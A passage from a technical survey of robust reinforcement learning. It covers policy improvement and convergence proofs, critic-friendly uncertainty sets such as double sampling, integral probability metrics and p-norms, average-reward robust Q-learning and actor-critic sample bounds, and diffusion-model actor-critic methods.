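To see that the update can't make the policy worse, follow the new policy under its own worst-case kernel. At each step, the expected old value of the next state is at least its minimum over the uncertainty set, because this kernel belongs to the set. Adding up along the run gives

new robust value − old robust value ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) Σ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] Q_old(s,a)

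Here d counts the new policy's visits under its own worst-case kernel. These visits are unknown, but the inner sum is never negative, because the update could have left the probabilities unchanged. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, so the robust value doesn't fall in any state.

This formula is an equality for ordinary decision processes, but Li and colleagues give a three-state example where the robust version is a strict inequality. In state C, nature chooses whether the process moves to A or B, and both lead back to C. Every action in B loses 1, and the policy's current action in A loses 2. Nature therefore always chooses A, and the policy's value in C is −9.47 at γ = 0.9. A better policy avoids the loss in A. Nature then switches to B, and the value in C rises to −4.74. The new policy never visits A in its worst case, so the right-hand side of the formula is zero even though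 the value has improved by 4.74.

To measure how far a policy is from the optimum, they therefore weight states instead by how often the optimal policy visits them under the current policy's worst-case kernel. In the example, that kernel still leads to A, where the policy can be improved. With these weights, the first-order gain from switching to the optimal policy, divided by 1 − γ, is at least the distance to the optimum. If no state offers a first-order gain, the current policy is optimal.

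### Convergence and the effect of critic errors

With exact Q-values and growing step sizes, each update multiplies the bound on the distance to the optimum by 1 − (1 − γ)/M. M is the largest ratio, over all states and all kernels in the set, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to that state's weight in the objective. With 100 equally weighted states, M is at most 100, so at γ = 0.9 the bound falls tenfold in at most about 2,300 updates. This rate holds for any compact (s,a)-rectangular set, and the number of updates needed to get within ε of the optimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

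The step sizes behind this result grow extremely fast. For equally weighted states, Li and colleagues suggest a growth factor based on S/(1 − γ), so with 100 states each step would be about 1,000 times as large as the previous one. After a few updates, the actor puts nearly all its probability on the action with the highest robust Q-value. The method is then almost the same as robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the best action in every state. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, which reduces it at least tenfold in 22 rounds, so the bound of 2,300 is very loose.

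A constant step size keeps the changes gradual. If the penalty is the squared distance between the old and new probabilities and the step size is proportional to 1/ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε updates. The smoothed contamination gradient needs about 1/ε³.

If each entry of the critic is off by at most e, each update adds at most 4e/(1 − γ) to the bound. The total over all updates is at most 4Me/(1 − γ)², or 40,000 times e in the example with 100 states. Once the steps are large enough to be greedy, the usual argument for policy iteration gives a better bound of 2e/(1 − γ)², or 200 times e. In either case, a persistent critic error doesn't average out over the actor's updates, so a stricter target for the policy requires a more accurate critic. With a temporal-difference critic trained in the nominal environment, Li and colleagues obtain a total sample requirement of order 1/ε²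 for growing step sizes and 1/ε³ for a constant one. The earlier guarantee for contamination sets was of order 1/ε⁷.

All this assumes that the policy can change its action probabilities in each state independently. If states share parameters, how often each state is visited matters again. In the earlier example of an agent that can't tell states A and B apart, nominal runs start in A and never leave it. An actor that weights states by nominal visits would so optimize only for A, and get a robust return of 6.9 instead of the best possible 10. Robust Q-values alone can't correct this, because the error is in how the actor weights the states.

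### Uncertainty sets chosen for the critic

For large problems, the critic must be able to estimate the worst case from a few samples, without searching all states. In 2023, Ruida Zhou and colleagues proposed robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), which uses two kinds of uncertainty set chosen to make this possible. Huang and colleagues report that RNAC learns from data collected by running the current policy in the nominal environment and has finite-time guarantees for both linear and general function approximation.

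The first kind of set uses double sampling, in which the simulator returns two or more next states for the same state-action pair and nature may shift weight among them. If two samples have values v₁ and v₂, and nature can change their weights from ½ and ½ to ¼ and ¾, the worst case is the mean of v₁ and v₂ minus a quarter of their absolute difference. In the running example, this worst case averages 6.3.

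This estimate is unbiased because the sampling procedure defines the set. For an ordinary KL set, an estimate from two samples would be biased, but double sampling defines the correct value as the average of its estimates.

The drawback is that the number of samples limits how far nature can shift the probabilities. With two samples, the worst case in the running example is 5.4, which occurs when nature always picks the worse one. A disaster with a nominal probability of one in a million can become at most twice as likely with two samples, or ten times as likely with ten. The set is therefore better suited to moderate changes in likely outcomes than to rare failures.

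RNAC's second kind of set uses an integral probability metric. This measures the distance between two distributions as the most that the expected value of any function in a chosen family can differ between them. Choosing functions with values between 0 and 1 gives the TV distance, and choosing functions whose slope is at most 1 gives the Wasserstein distance.

If the critic is a weighted sum of features, a convenient family consists of all weighted sums whose weight vector has length at most 1. A critic with weight vector w is then its length ‖w‖ times a member of the family, so changing the transition probabilities within a radius of δ lowers the expected next-state value by at most δ‖w‖. The weight of a constant feature is left out of ‖w‖, since changing the probabilities can't change that feature's expectation. For two features with weights 3 and 4, the length is 5, so a radius of 0.2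 gives a correction of at most 1. The critic's update can subtract this correction from V(s′) for a single observed next state, without searching for the lowest-value state.

### Closed forms for p-norm sets

A p-norm set contains the distributions P + x for which the p-norm of the perturbation x is at most β. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute entries of x, each raised to the power p. Ignoring the requirement that probabilities can't be negative, the worst-case next-state value is

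E[v] − β × min over c of ‖v − c‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p = 2, the minimum is the square root of the sum of squared deviations of v from its unweighted average over states. In the running example it is 7.12, so β = 0.2 gives a worst case of 5.78. For p = 1, the uncertainty set is a TV set, and the correction is the radius σ times the difference between the highest and lowest values. At σ = 0.2 this gives the exact worst case, 7.2 − 2 = 5.2.

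Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, credit Kumar and colleagues (2023) with the closed form for p-norm sets. They say that a learner can compute robust values for p-norm, integral-probability-metric and contamination sets without more samples. This is possible because the corrections in the formulas depend on the value function and the radius but not on P, so one next state gives an unbiased target.

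However, if the radius is the same everywhere, so is the correction, and the ranking of actions doesn't change, as in the early method of Roy and colleagues. For the action that always leads to the state worth 6.8, the p = 1 formula gives 6.8 − 2 = 4.8, so the uncertain action looks better at 5.2. But the exact TV value of the certain action is 5.44, because nature can't take probability from the state worth 10 when the action never leads there. The exact TV set would therefore change the policy, but the formula doesn't.

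A radius that varies between actions avoids this, as does an s-rectangular set, which has one uncertainty budget for all the actions in a state. With such a set, the correction also depends on how the policy spreads its probability, and it is smaller for a policy that randomises. Double sampling doesn't have this problem. With weights of ¼ and ¾, it lowers the uncertain action's value to 6.3 and leaves the certain action's value at 6.8.

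Ma and colleagues present an algorithm that maximises reward under constraints. It can use any critic that computes robust values, so it works with any uncertainty set for which such a critic exists. It also doesn't need the multiplier λ that other constrained methods use to add the reward and the constrained quantity together. They construct a two-state problem where even the best choice of λ gives a value higher than any policy that satisfies the constraint can achieve. An algorithm based on λ may still find a good policy, but the usual proof that it does so no longer applies. In a grid world and a mountain-car task, their method satisfied the constraints in the worst case, while its non-robust counterpart could violate them.

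### Long-run average reward

*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between robust Q-learning and actor-critic methods, since it develops both for the same contamination, TV and Wasserstein sets. Both aim to maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, under the worst kernel in the set. This suits tasks such as managing a ride-hailing fleet or scheduling a factory, where results matter equally at every point in time.

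A machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. Under the nominal kernel, it breaks with probability 0.1 and returns to work with probability 0.5. It therefore works 83% of the time, for an average reward of 0.83. A TV set of radius 0.1 also contains a kernel with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, which lowers the average reward to 0.67.

Total rewards are infinite, so the Q-function has to measure something else. If g is the robust average reward, Q(s,a) is the expected total of all future differences between the reward and g. The Bellman equation is

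g + Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + min over q in U(s,a) of Σ q(s′) max over b of Q(s′,b)

In the example, the working state is worth 1.67 more than the broken one. Only such differences are meaningful, because the equation still holds if the same number is added to every Q-value.

### A contraction without a discount factor

Without the factor γ, two Q-tables that differ by 5 in every entry still differ by 5 after the update. A common difference doesn't matter, so the analysis can ignore it and measure only how much the differences vary between entries. Such a measure, which is zero for any constant table, is called a semi-norm. The simplest is the span, the highest entry minus the lowest.

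In the machine example, suppose two value functions differ by 5 in the working state and by 0 in the broken one, so the span of the difference is 5. One step under the kernel with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 turns the differences into 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 0.4 × 5 = 2, which reduces the span to 2. The span shrinks because both states can lead to the same next states, so each new difference is a weighted average of the old ones. Across all kernels in the TV set of radius 0.1, one step leaves at most 60% of the span.

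The guarantee fails if the uncertainty set is too large. At a radius of 0.5, nature can make both the working and the broken state permanent. The chain then never moves between them, so the span doesn't have to shrink. The paper's theorems therefore restrict the radius.

In larger problems, two states may have no next state in common and mix only after several steps, during which the greedy policy can also change. The paper handles this with a semi-norm built from all deterministic policies and all kernels in the set. It proves that the robust update for the optimal Q-function shrinks this semi-norm by a fixed factor. Earlier work had shown such a contraction only for evaluating a single policy. The semi-norm is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

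### The same sampling methods in both algorithms

In every round, the Q-learning version uses a simulator to estimate the worst-case next-state value for each state-action pair. It uses one sample for contamination sets and the capped multilevel estimator for TV and Wasserstein sets. It then moves each entry towards the reward plus this estimate, and subtracts the value of one fixed entry from the whole table. The subtraction stops the table from drifting, and the learner doesn't need a separate estimate of g.

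The actor-critic version repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the current policy's state values and average reward g with robust temporal-difference learning.
2. For every state-action pair, it averages a batch of estimates of the worst-case next-state value, adds the reward and subtracts g to obtain the Q-values.
3. It updates each state by mirror ascent with a squared-distance penalty, using step sizes that grow geometrically.

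| | Q-learning | Actor-critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of samples | simulator | simulator, with fresh samples for each policy |
| Nominal chain | can reach every state from every other, without a fixed cycle, under every deterministic policy | the same under every policy |
| Further mixing condition | enough mixing while the policy changes | none beyond limits on the radius |
| Worst-case estimate | one sample or capped multilevel | the same, averaged over a batch |
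| Samples, contamination | SA/ε² | SA/ε² |
| Samples, TV and Wasserstein | SA/ε² | (SA)²/ε² |

The table omits logarithms and problem-dependent constants. The two conditions on the nominal chain are equivalent, since a randomised policy can make every transition that some deterministic policy makes. The Q-learning proof needs the additional mixing condition because the greedy policy may change at any update, whereas the critic evaluates one policy at a time.

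The shared condition is strict. It fails if a robot can choose to stay where it is, because a policy that always stays never reaches another state. It also fails if a goal or a hole ends the episode, unless the process restarts afterwards.

The extra factor of SA for TV and Wasserstein sets comes from the critic. It averages multilevel estimates, which occasionally take very large values, and needs all SA averages to be accurate at the same time. With 1,000 state-action pairs and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 10⁵ samples for Q-learning and 10⁸ for actor-critic. A more robust way of averaging might remove most of the difference. The comparison may also overstate the gap, because the constants left out of the Q-learning bound may depend on the size of the problem.

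According to *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, earlier policy gradient methods for this problem assumed exact robust Q-values, and earlier Q-learning results gave no convergence rate. A model-free method that is neither Q-learning nor actor-critic had already reached order 1/ε². The paper's simulations are meant only to illustrate the qualitative behaviour of its algorithms.

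### Continuous states and actions

Huang and colleagues, whose dual forms appeared at the start, develop an actor-critic method for continuous states and actions under Wasserstein, TV, KL and chi-square sets. The method first fits a model of the nominal kernel to a fixed dataset, so it isn't model-free. This model is a diffusion model, a neural network that generates a next state by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

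In each round, the learner runs the current policy in the nominal environment to collect state-action pairs. For each pair, it generates a batch of next states from the fitted model instead of using the observed next state, averages the critic over the policy's actions, and solves the dual form for that batch. Each batch must be at least as large as the number of pairs, so a round with 10,000 pairs requires at least 100 million generated next states.

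The critic's targets are noisy and depend on the critic itself, so minimising the squared distance to them would favour critics whose targets have little noise. The learner therefore fits a second function to the same targets and subtracts its squared error from the critic's. Both errors contain the same noise, so the subtraction cancels it. It does not remove the bias from computing a worst case with a limited batch, or any error in the model.

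The actor is a second diffusion model. The learner samples actions from the current policy and weights each one by exp(Q/λ), so that the new model produces actions with high robust values more often. This is the mirror descent update with a KL penalty and a step size of 1/λ. The weights let the learner apply the update without calculating the probability density of any action. The learner also adds a little noise and occasionally takes a uniformly random action to keep exploring.

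Huang and colleagues bound the error of the critic, the error of the actor's action distribution, and the gap between the final policy's robust return and the optimum. If d is the number of state and action dimensions together and n the number of pairs collected per round, the gap shrinks as

n^(−2/((d + 2)(d + 3)))

up to logarithms. With two state dimensions and one action dimension, the exponent is −1/15, so halving the gap takes about 33,000 times as many pairs. With 20 dimensions in total, the exponent is −1/253.

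This rate also requires a large dataset for fitting the model. For Wasserstein, TV and chi-square sets, the dataset must grow as a power of n, roughly n³ in three dimensions if the nominal kernel has a smoothness index of 1. For KL sets, the dataset and the batches must both grow exponentially, as exp(n^(1/(d + 2))). In three dimensions, ignoring constants, this exponential is about 22,000 for n = 100,000, and halving the gap would raise it to about 5 × 10³⁴. The cause is again the sensitivity of KL sets to rare outcomes, which a model fitted to a finite dataset may miss.

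The theory also assumes that every action in every state can lead directly to any region of the state space, with a probability density above some fixed minimum. A robot that moves only a short distance at each step doesn't satisfy this. The paper reports no experiments. It leaves those to future work, along with the use of data from consecutive steps of one run. It describes distributionally robust soft actor-critic, by Cui and colleagues (2026), as closely related. That method also learns a generative model of the nominal kernel, but it covers only KL sets and rewards the policy for staying random.

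### Samples for each policy update

*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* argues that existing robust Q-learning and policy gradient methods typically need to sample at least on the order of 1/ε next states at each state for every update to keep the bias within the target accuracy ε. It adds that these methods in effect estimate the transition probabilities, so they aren't model-free in the usual sense.

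For policy gradients, it cites Wang and Zou's method for contamination sets, which is a poor example. That method's critic has an unbiased target from a single next state, and it needs many samples per policy update only because it must evaluate each new policy accurately. The average-reward actor-critic method also avoids most of the bias with few samples, using a multilevel estimator. It still needs about 1/ε² samples per policy because it evaluates each one to accuracy ε with fresh samples. At ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 samples before constants and the dependence on problem size, compared with 100 for controlling the bias alone.
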